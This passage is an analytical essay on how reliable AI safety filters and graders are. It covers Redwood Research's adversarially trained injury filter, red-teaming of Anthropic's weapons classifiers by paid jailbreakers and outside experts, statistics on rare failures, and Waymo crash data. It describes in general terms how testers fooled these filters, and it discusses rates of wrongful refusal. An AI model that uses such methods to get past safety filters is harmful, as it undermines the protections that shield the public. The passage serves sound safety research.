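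OpenAI also continues to build specialised classifiers, including one for images of child sexual abuse, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings*. In OpenAI's early internal tests, it cut the number of images that people had to review by 48% while finding about as many abusive ones as the existing system. That is a large reduction in distressing work, but comparing the two systems can't reveal abusive images that both miss.

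A model that reads the policy could help find harmful texts that a small classifier misses. In the invented example, 400 of the 990,000 texts with low scores were harmful. Suppose the model reads all 990,000, catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. People would then have about 10,300 texts to review, of which 1 in 28 would be harmful, compared with 1 in 2,475 in a random sample. Both filters would miss the other 40 harmful texts, which people could find only through random audits.

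## Redwood Research's injury filter: trying to remove the last failures

Active learning at OpenAI can only select harmful texts that turn up in traffic. A team can also pay people to write texts that fool its filter, train the filter on them and repeat. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes an attempt to do this at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. The Redwood team wanted a filter that never made one particular mistake, whereas most developers of graders want fewer mistakes on average.

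### A simple task and a strict standard

A language model trained on fan fiction reads three sentences of a story and writes the next one. The filter, a trained classifier, estimates the probability that this sentence injures a character. Anything at least as bad as a cut or a bruise counts as an injury, including illness and death. If the probability is above a threshold, the filter rejects the sentence and the language model writes another, up to 100 times. The team calls it a catastrophe whenever the filter passes an injurious sentence.

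The task stands in for settings in which a single failure could be disastrous. Ziegler and colleagues chose it because non-experts can recognize an injury and small models do the job reasonably well. This simplicity let them aim for a level of reliability that machine-learning researchers rarely study.

They also assumed that people can recognize any catastrophe they examine during training. The obstacle is cost, since a company might pay people to closely check tens of thousands of outputs but not the hundreds of millions that a deployed system produces. Assuming that people recognize failures excludes the problem behind GPT-4o's sycophantic update, where users approved of bad replies. The experiment therefore tests whether judgments that are nearly always right can remove a grader's last failures. Two labellers still gave different answers on 0.39% of ordinary test texts and 10.2% of the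 texts written to fool the filter.

### Three rounds of hard examples

Redwood trained the first filter on 166,210 labelled texts. In the first round of attacks, contractors wrote injurious texts that the filter passed, which added 1,492 examples to the training data. A language model then reworded such texts to produce 12,514 more. In the last round, contractors edited texts with a tool that suggested changes, which added 4,904. People labelled every new text and judged many harmless, including about four-fifths of the reworded ones.

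To compare the rounds, the team trained a filter on the data available after each one. The team removed an ordinary text for every hard example it added, which kept the total at 166,210, so a larger training set could not explain an improvement. By the end, hard examples made up 11% of the set.

Contractors then tried to fool the first and final filters. The table shows the average time they took to find each failure, with 95% confidence intervals.

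| | First filter | Final filter |
|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |

The team also tested all four filters on 100,033 ordinary texts, of which people had labelled 2,447 as injurious.

| Training data | Injurious texts missed | Harmless texts rejected | Injuries per 100,000 accepted sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
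| Ordinary texts only | 2 | 25.5% | 3.0 (0–7.0) |
| Plus contractors' texts | 3 | 27.0% | 4.9 (0–10.0) |
| Plus rewordings | 2 | 27.8% | 3.4 (0–8.0) |
| Plus edits made with the tool | 2 | 24.5% | 2.2 (0–5.6) |

The last column estimates how often an injury would get through in use. It gives more weight to story openings for which the filter rejects most continuations, because the language model generates continuations until one passes. Without a filter, about 2,400 sentences in 100,000 were injurious. The first filter cut injuries by a factor of about 800 before the team added any hard examples.

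Most of that reliability came from the threshold. Lowering it catches more injuries but also rejects more harmless text. The team set each filter's threshold as low as it could without noticeably reducing quality. The filters then rejected any sentence with more than about a 0.2% estimated probability of injury, including a quarter of harmless texts. Readers hardly noticed, because another sentence replaced each rejected one. They preferred the filtered stories in 49.2% to 49.6% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no loss of quality. Ziegler and colleagues caution that such a strict threshold may reduce quality more in other writing tasks.

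Even 2.2 injuries per 100,000 sentences is far from the goal. A system that wrote 100 million sentences would let through about 2,200 injuries.

### Too few misses to compare

Two misses in 2,447 is a rate of 0.08%, but the 95% interval runs from 0.01% to 0.3%. At a true miss rate of 0.3%, the test would produce about seven misses on average, and two or fewer only about 2% of the time. So two filters could get the same result even if one misses injuries many times as often as the other. Even a filter that missed nothing in this test could have a true miss rate of up to 0.12%, by the rule of three (3 divided by the number of cases).

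Suppose retraining had halved the miss rate. To show this at two standard errors, the team would need about 10,000 injurious texts if the retrained filter missed only texts that the original also missed, and about 29,000 if the two filters had no misses in common. Only 2.4% of ordinary texts are injurious, so people would have to label between 400,000 and 1.2 million texts to find that many.

The same test contained over 97,000 harmless texts, enough to measure wrongful rejections well. The final filter rejected one percentage point fewer of these texts than the first filter did, which is a small gain but more than sampling error would explain. Chance differences between training runs could still have produced it.

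With so few misses, each label matters a great deal. Together, the four filters missed four different texts, only one of which the researchers considered clearly injurious. It mentioned a character who had died, and only the final filter caught it. In one of the other three, a character remarks that somebody "didn't look so good" last time, which could mean that he was hurt, ill or drunk. Because of a miscommunication, the people who labelled the test texts couldn't answer "unsure".

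Labellers may also have overlooked some injuries. The final filter passed about 74,000 texts that people had labelled harmless. If 1 in 10,000 of those did contain an injury, the filter would have about seven more failures than the two recorded.

### The team's reassessment

Redwood first announced its results in a blog post. Later in 2022, the team wrote that the post's tone had been too positive and that they regretted giving a misleading impression of how much they had accomplished. The team had wanted a filter that, as far as anyone could tell, never let an injury through, but random samples still contained failures, and retraining on hard examples hadn't reduced their rate.

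Serious failures remained too. Contractors mostly produced borderline cases, such as an indirect hint that somebody had died earlier, but Ziegler and colleagues report that one of the researchers, using the same tool, took about an hour to write a text with an unmistakable death that got past the filter.

The team blamed part of this on its instructions. It had asked contractors to push the filter's score as low as possible while keeping the text injurious, so they wrote texts that were only just injurious. It would now reward them for finding the clearest and most serious failures, and it would retrain the filter much more often. During the last round it had updated the filter only once, and many contractors kept using the same few tactics. Frequent updates might have made the filter more resistant to those tactics and forced contractors to find others.

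The filter may also have been too small to learn from the hard examples. With an ordinary threshold of 50%, it classified over 99% of the held-out tool edits as harmless, although people had labelled most of them injurious. This had been hidden because the filter's actual threshold was very low.

The team would also change the task, because its filter could fail simply by misunderstanding a sentence, and a larger model would make fewer such mistakes. They were more worried about AI systems that cause harm through skill, so they wanted a task in which a weak model would almost never fail. They didn't regard the project as proof that the method can't work, since their own choices might explain the result.

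### Rarer, or only harder to find?

Contractors took twice as long to find a failure. The filter may have had fewer failures of every kind, or only fewer of the kind that contractors knew how to write.

Retraining removed some weaknesses, since later filters caught more of the texts written to fool earlier ones. But texts that fooled the final filter worked nearly as well on the earlier filters, so most of its remaining weaknesses were old ones that retraining hadn't fixed.

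But these tests used texts from the same contractors. In its reassessment, the team suspected that much of the gain came from the filter learning to spot signs that someone had written a text to fool it. A filter that had learned only this would be harder for the contractors to fool, but it wouldn't catch more injuries in ordinary stories.

Suppose a tenth of a filter's ordinary misses are texts like the contractors', and retraining fixes half of that tenth. Contractors would then take about twice as long to find a failure, while ordinary misses would fall by only 5%. Redwood's results fit this explanation, and they also fit a halving of ordinary misses, which its test was too small to detect. The experiment shows that failures became harder to find by the methods the team had trained against, but not whether they became rarer in ordinary use.

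### Anthropic's filters for weapons questions

Later work at Anthropic used much larger searches for failures. The company's filters are meant to stop its chatbot Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained the first generation on examples that language models had written from a list of rules, so human judgment enters mainly through the rules and red-teaming. In automated tests, the filters reduced the share of successful attacks from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

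Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compare a version of those filters with three later designs. They paid people to look for a single attack that worked on most of eight test questions. A serious failure is an attack that gets answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. Language models scored the answers, so the counts of serious failures also depend on automated graders. The intervals in the table treat all attempts as independent.

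| Design | Serious failures | Per million attempts (95% interval) | Live requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 18.7 (10–32) | 0.073% |
| Second design | 2 in 226,000 | 8.8 (1–32) | 0.038% |
| Third design | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 (3–21) | 0.036% |
| Final design | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 (0.1–28) | 0.050% |

The final design has the lowest failure rate, but that rate is based on a single failure. If the design were as vulnerable as the first generation, testers would still have found at most one failure about 15% of the time. Together, the three later designs had 8 failures in 993,000 attempts. If nothing had improved, 8 or fewer would occur about 4% of the time. This is fair evidence that the later filters are better than the first generation, but it isn't enough to rank them against each other. The comparison is also less certain than the intervals suggest,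 because one person makes many related attempts, and because the test questions, the rewards and the version of Claude behind the filters changed during the project.

As at Redwood, the results depended on who was searching for attacks. No attack in the paid program got the third design to answer all eight questions in about as much detail as an unprotected model would. Experts outside the program, with substantial effort, found attacks on that design that worked across most questions. Anthropic states that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defenses.

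### The cost in wrongful refusals

Redwood could reject a quarter of harmless sentences because the language model would write another, but a Claude user whose harmless question is refused doesn't get an answer. An early version of Anthropic's filters, which Sharma and colleagues built mainly to be hard to fool, refused far more requests than later ones. Their improved version raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or 3,800 extra refusals per million requests. The final design refuses 500 per million, and some of those refusals may be correct.

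The later redesigns don't account for all of that reduction. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the first generation for their comparison, it refused only 0.073% of requests. The final design also refuses slightly more requests than the two before it, so its lower failure rate may be partly due to a stricter filter.

A refusal rate averaged over all traffic can also be low even when a few users are refused often. If one request in 500 were about biology and every refusal fell on those requests, an overall refusal rate of 0.05% would mean that a quarter of biology questions went unanswered.

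Anthropic accepted a much larger loss of usefulness for Claude Fable 5, a more capable model that it released in June 2026. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that it deliberately launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked and sent to a weaker model, because misuse could be catastrophic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* calls this a safety margin, meaning that the filters also block requests that are probably harmless and let through only those that look very clearly safe. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the safeguards cut Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 93.18% to 55.56%.

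In August, Anthropic rewrote the biology filter's rules with expert advice and retrained the filter. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Updates Claude Fable 5 Biology Safeguards* reports that this cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85% in tests. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, and Anthropic expects some wrongful blocks to remain. Retraining can also increase wrongful blocks. After complaints about a different Fable 5 filter, which covers the development of advanced AI, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false alarms as the company adapted its filters to new threats.

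Anthropic also checked that the retrained biology filter still caught harmful content, which is harder to establish than the drop in blocked requests. The final design had one serious failure in 198,000 attempts, so even a doubling of that rate could easily go unnoticed in a test of the same size.

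## Self-driving cars and safety-critical software: showing that failures are rare

Anthropic's final filter failed so rarely in tests that its true failure rate remained very uncertain. Engineers who build aircraft controls, reactor protection systems and driverless cars have faced this problem for decades. They need failure rates so low that a test of any practical length will probably record no failures.

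### The rule of three

Suppose people judge a random sample of *n* outputs that a grader has passed, and all of them are good. The true rate of bad outputs among those it passes, *p*, can still be above zero. If each output is bad with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of finding none is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

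(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* log(1 − *p*) = −3.00. For small *p*, log(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the rule of three, a sample of 3,000 judged cases with no failures shows that the failure rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. Showing that it is probably below one in a million takes about three million cases. At a minute each, that is 50,000 hours, or about 28 years of full-time work. A single failure in a sample of *n* cases raises the bound from 3/*n* to 4.7/*n*, so the team would need 4.7 million cases.

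The judges also make mistakes. If they wrongly flag 1 good case in 1,000, they will raise about 3,000 false alarms in three million cases. A grader that fails once in a million would have about three real failures in the same three million cases. A second judge could review the flagged cases, which would leave about three false alarms if the two judges' mistakes were independent. If a tenth of the flagged cases are confusing enough to mislead both judges, about 300 false alarms will remain. Redwood's two labellers disagreed on 0.39% of ordinary texts, a rate that would produce 11,700 disputes in three million cases. With that many disputes, the measured failure rate depends mostly on how the team settles them.

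Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, ask how long a system that has never failed will keep working. Suppose that nobody knows anything about its failure rate λ before the test, so all rates are equally plausible. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, the plausibility of each rate is proportional to e^(−λ*t*₀). Averaging the chance of surviving another *t* hours, e^(−λ*t*), over all these rates gives

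P(no failure in the next *t* hours) = *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

If *t* equals *t*₀, the probability is one half. By the same reasoning, a grader that has handled three million cases without a mistake has only an even chance of handling the next three million without one, and a popular product could generate that many cases in a day.

Good evidence from before the test would justify more confidence, but Littlewood and Strigini doubt that developers usually have it. If a company's development method has produced a reliable system in all ten of its past projects, and we know nothing else, the expected chance of success in the next project is 11/12, or 92%. That is far too low to support a claim of one failure in a million.

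### A billion hours without a failure

The usual requirement for critical systems on airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this isn't excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of such a failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how much testing it would take to confirm a very low failure rate. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, its average time to failure is about ten billion hours, or more than a million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years, on average, to produce the first failure.

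They then considered whether a team could show sooner that failures were rare enough by fixing each bug as it appeared and extrapolating the improvement. In one earlier experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on 0.08% after the sixth. If it kept improving at that very fast rate, the program would meet the aviation requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

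Systems that act rarely are easier to test. If a system acts once a day and a computer can run ten test cases a second, Butler and Finelli's expected test time falls to 1.3 years. Graders seem well suited to this kind of testing because they can score stored texts much faster than users produce them. But Butler and Finelli note that someone also has to determine whether each answer was correct. For a grader, that usually requires a human judgment, so most of the work remains even with faster computers.

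Safety standards reflect these limits. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but includes the caveat that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. The airliner software guidelines that Littlewood and Strigini quote call for good development practice and documentation but set no numerical limit on software errors, because no available method could confirm one with enough confidence.

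### What 271 million driverless miles established

Driverless cars are the best example of a system that has since had a great deal of real use. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. The US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

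Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers takes much longer. If their true death rate were 20% below the human one, a test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference would need about 11 billion miles, or roughly 500 years of driving by the same fleet. The human rate also changes over time; it was 1.73 in 1994. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers couldn't prove the cars safe by test-driving them before release.

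At the time, Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. By the end of June 2026, Waymo, which grew out of that project, had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, carrying passengers in five urban areas. Waymo compares its cars' crashes, regardless of fault, with those expected of average human drivers on similar streets. The counts below are calculated from the differences and percentages it publishes.

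| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |

Three serious crashes instead of 58 is far too large a difference to be due to chance. If we treat the human figure as exact, the 95% interval for the reduction is about 85% to 99%.

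The same miles provide much less evidence about deaths. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have had about three over that distance. Waymo's total is still slightly below RAND's minimum of 275 million miles, so it would be just too small even if there had been no deaths. *Data*, a 2026 news article about Waymo in Phoenix, reports that a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car in September 2025, fell into the road and died after another car hit them. If that death is counted, the upper bound on Waymo's death rate is at least 1.7 per 100 million miles, which is above the human average. The Waymo car may well have done nothing wrong, but excluding such cases would require judging fault in every human crash too.

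The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, reports in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting only crashes that people would normally report to the police. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. According to Carrier Management (2026), the reduction was 76% in Phoenix but 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin the driverless cars crashed 4% more often. The study had only 64 driverless crashes in about 50 million miles, and few of those miles were in Austin. IIHS also found 81% fewer crashes with injuries, close to Waymo's own figure.

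An estimated 32% of injury crashes between human drivers are never reported to police, so Waymo raises the human crash rate in its comparison to account for them. Without this correction, its reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The human benchmark excludes freeways, so the results don't apply there.

Evidence of this kind is harder to collect for a grader. A crash leaves damage, sensor records and often a police report, whereas a bad output that a filter passes may go unnoticed. A filter that handles 271 million texts without a complaint therefore has far fewer than 271 million judged cases. Waymo also drove its miles over years in which it presumably changed its software many times, so they are strong evidence about its average past service but weaker evidence about the newest version. The same is true of human judgments of a grader's earlier versions.

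### A long tail of failures

A data flywheel also fixes the failures it finds, so the failure rate should fall over time. Littlewood and Strigini give figures from tests of a military-style command and control system. The program's estimated time between failures was 289 units after the 40th failure and 1,054 after the 130th. Total test time grew from 6,380 units to 74,364 between those two points, so about 12 times as much testing made the program about 3.6 times as reliable.

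Common faults show up early, so testers remove them first. The faults that remain are harder to find, and fixing each one improves the software less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

A simple model shows how fast the returns shrink. Number the kinds of failure from the most common to the rarest, and let kind *i* occur in a share *c* · *i*^(−*a*) of cases. The exponent *a* must be above 1, or the shares would add up to infinity. Suppose that the team completely fixes a kind of failure the first time a person judges an example. After *n* judgments, it has probably seen every kind that occurs more than once in *n* cases, which means roughly the first *k* = (*cn*)^(1/*a*) kinds. The unseen ones add up to about

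*c* · *k*^(1−*a*) / (*a* − 1)

which is proportional to *n*^(−(1−1/*a*)).

If *a* is 2, the remaining failure rate falls with the square root of the number of judgments, so cutting it tenfold takes a hundred times as many judgments. The same cut takes a thousand times as many if *a* is 1.5, and about 32 times as many if *a* is 3. The command and control figures fit an *a* of about 2.1, but they come from one program and depend partly on the statistical model behind the estimates.

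The failure rate falls much faster if there are only finitely many kinds of failure. Suppose there are *K* kinds, each with probability *q*. Each is still unseen after *n* judgments with probability (1 − *q*)^*n*, so the remaining failure rate is about *Kq* · e^(−*qn*), which falls exponentially. The table compares two graders that initially fail in 1% of cases, one with 100 equally common kinds of failure and the other with a long tail with *a* = 2.

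| Judgments | Failures per million, finite list | Failures per million, long tail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 3,679 | 691 |
| 100,000 | 0.5 | 219 |
| 1,000,000 | practically 0 | 69 |

The first grader reaches one failure per million after about 92,000 judgments, while the second needs about 4.8 billion. But after 10,000 judgments the second looks much better, because most of its failures were of a few common kinds that people found quickly. Fast early progress is therefore a poor reason to expect the last failures to be gone soon.

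A finite list of kinds of failure can also look like a long tail for a long time. If the rarest kind occurs once in a billion cases, people will probably need to judge about a billion cases before they see it.

Choosing cases well gives the loop a one-time improvement. OpenAI's active learning found about 20 times as many violent texts per label as random selection. If it worked equally well on every kind of failure, the long-tail grader would have about 4.5 times fewer failures for the same number of judgments, but each further tenfold reduction would still take a hundred times as many judgments. In practice, the improvement would be smaller for the rarest kinds of failure, because active learning misses harmful texts that the filter confidently passes.

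Andrej Karpathy, who led AI development at Tesla, described the same experience in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He called the work on self-driving cars a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has the first nine, and each further nine, such as from 99% to 99.9%, takes about the same amount of work. He thought Tesla had gained two or three nines in his five years there. His claim that each nine takes equal work is an impression rather than a measurement, and it is more optimistic than the long-tail model, in which each nine needs a hundred times as many judgments when *a* is 2. They could both be right if a growing fleet collects and sorts data automatically, so that each new case takes the engineers less work.

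### When one example does not fix a failure

In the model, a single example removes a whole kind of failure, which is optimistic for a grader that learns from examples. If each example has only a 10% chance of removing its kind of failure, the team needs ten times as many judgments to reach the same failure rate, but the shape of the curve stays the same. If the grader can't learn some kinds at all, because it is too small or the judges disagree about them, the failure rate will level off at their combined frequency. Redwood's injury filter had this difficulty, since most texts that fooled its final version also fooled earlier ones.

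Fixes can also cause new failures. Littlewood and Strigini report evidence that some large programs stop improving after many fixes, because each new fix is as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it. In the long-tail model, this happens because the remaining faults cause failures less and less often, while the risk of a bad fix stays the same. Suppose a fix adds new failures at an average rate of one in a million cases. Fixing a fault that causes a failure once in 10,000 cases still improves reliability on average, but fixing one that causes a failure once in ten million cases reduces it.

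Retraining a grader probably carries more risk of new failures than editing a conventional program, because it changes the weights behind every verdict. Even a prompt change can cause new failures. The notes in Jwa and colleagues' experiment turned at least 16 correct verdicts into wrong ones. To establish that a fix caused no new failures, a team has to test the corrected system for a long time. If the team needs to show a failure rate below one in a million and can't assume anything about the new version, it needs another three million judged cases after each update.

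### Selection makes rare errors common

A failure rate measured on random outputs can be far too low for a grader that chooses between outputs. Suppose that 1 output in 10,000 fools the grader into giving it the top score. If the system writes 1,000 answers and the grader picks the best, the chance that at least one of them fools it is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^1000 ≈ 0.095

The grader then picks that answer. Users would get a bad answer 9.5% of the time, although only 0.01% of answers have the fault. With 10,000 answers per question, they would get a bad one 63% of the time. A test on 1,000 random answers would probably miss the problem, since about 90% of such tests contain no faulty answers.

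The calculation assumes that these answers are spread evenly over all questions. If they all come from 1% of questions, only about 1% of the chosen answers will be bad, but almost every answer chosen for those questions will be bad.

To keep bad picks below 1 in 1,000 when a grader chooses from 1,000 answers, the failure rate among random answers has to be below about one in a million, which takes three million judgments to confirm. By the rule of three, judging just 3,000 picks and finding no failures gives the same assurance, because choosing those picks from three million answers already selects for the ones the grader is most likely to overrate. The result holds only for that grader, that system and that number of answers.

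Another approach is to estimate how likely rare failures are before anyone has seen them. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues measured how likely each question in a set was to produce a harmful response, such as instructions for making dangerous chemicals. The highest probability in the set rose predictably as they added questions, and they used this trend to forecast the highest probability in sets up to 1,000 times as large.

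A team could apply this to a grader by estimating how likely each question is to produce an answer that fools it. The team could then forecast failures too rare to appear in a test, but the forecast would depend on the trend continuing and on real users asking questions like those tested. Butler and Finelli warn that a statistical model that is accurate at moderate failure rates may be wrong at very low ones, and that no feasible test would reveal the error.

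### Can the last failures be removed?

Removing every failure is most plausible in a narrow domain. A grader that checks a form with 20 yes-or-no boxes can receive only 1,048,576 different inputs, so a team could test them all. If the grader always gives the same verdict on the same input and the team knows the right answers, the team could find and fix every failure. Testing every input is impossible with free text, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^80 different sequences of 20 words.

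A team can narrow a broad domain by refusing the cases it can't yet handle. *Data* reports that Waymo paused its freeway service in May 2026 to improve how its cars deal with construction sites. Anthropic did something similar when it blocked almost all biology questions. Refusing cases removes failures immediately, but users also lose the service in cases that would have gone well.

Formal proof can cover infinitely many inputs without testing any of them. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, add that formal proof is practical only if engineers design the system for it. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a proof can contain errors, and that it applies to a formal description of the system, which may not match the real world. They thought proofs might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but in 1993 they knew of no such case.

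Most graders have a more basic difficulty, because nobody can define "helpful" or "harmful" exactly enough for a proof to use. Collecting human judgments is a way around this. A proof could still establish something simpler and useful, such as that every output goes through the grader before reaching a user.

Passing doubtful cases to people helps if the grader can tell which cases are doubtful. Suppose a filter handles a million outputs a day and sends the most uncertain 1% to people, who spend a minute on each. That takes about 167 hours of work a day. If 90% of the filter's failures are among those cases and people catch 95% of them, 14.5% of the failures still get through. Even perfect reviewers could cut failures only tenfold, because the filter was confident about the other 10% and didn't send them for review. Confident failures are common in some graders, including the judge in Jwa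 and colleagues' study.

Independent layers could bring much larger gains. If two graders each miss 1 in 1,000 bad outputs and their mistakes are independent, both will miss the same output once in a million. But if a tenth of each grader's misses are on outputs that the other also misses, both will miss about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times as many. Adding another grader that misses those same outputs would hardly help.

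Software engineers tried this idea by having separate teams write the same program. In the best-known experiment, which Butler and Finelli describe, Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others. Suppose two graders each miss 0.01% of the bad outputs that are easy to judge and 9.01% of the hard ones, and 1% of bad outputs are hard. Each grader then misses 1 in 1,000 overall. Even if their mistakes are independent within each group, both graders miss the same bad output about 1 time in 12,000. Language models have another reason to fail together, because their mistakes become more alike as the models improve.

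Extra layers are still worthwhile. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, see clear evidence that using several versions makes a system more reliable than using one. But a team can't calculate the combined failure rate by multiplying the individual rates. Showing that two graders jointly miss fewer than one in a million takes as many judged cases as showing it for a single grader. Butler and Finelli give the example of two programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they were independent, they would fail together once in ten billion hours. If they actually fail together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably not reveal a single joint failure.

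Britain's nuclear industry avoided depending on such claims. Under the guidelines that Littlewood and Strigini cite, plant designers could not assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in every 10,000 times it was needed, however good it seemed. Any further protection had to come from separate safety mechanisms.

A similar target for a grader would be at most one miss in 10,000 bad outputs. To show that a grader meets it, a team would have to test it on about 30,000 bad outputs without a miss. Collecting that many is feasible for common faults, but a team would need about 176 million random prompts to collect 30,000 hateful threats at the rate OpenAI found in users' prompts. If the judged system produces a bad output only once in 10,000 cases, such a grader would let through one bad output per 100 million cases, provided that the system's worst outputs aren't also the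 ones the grader is most likely to misjudge.
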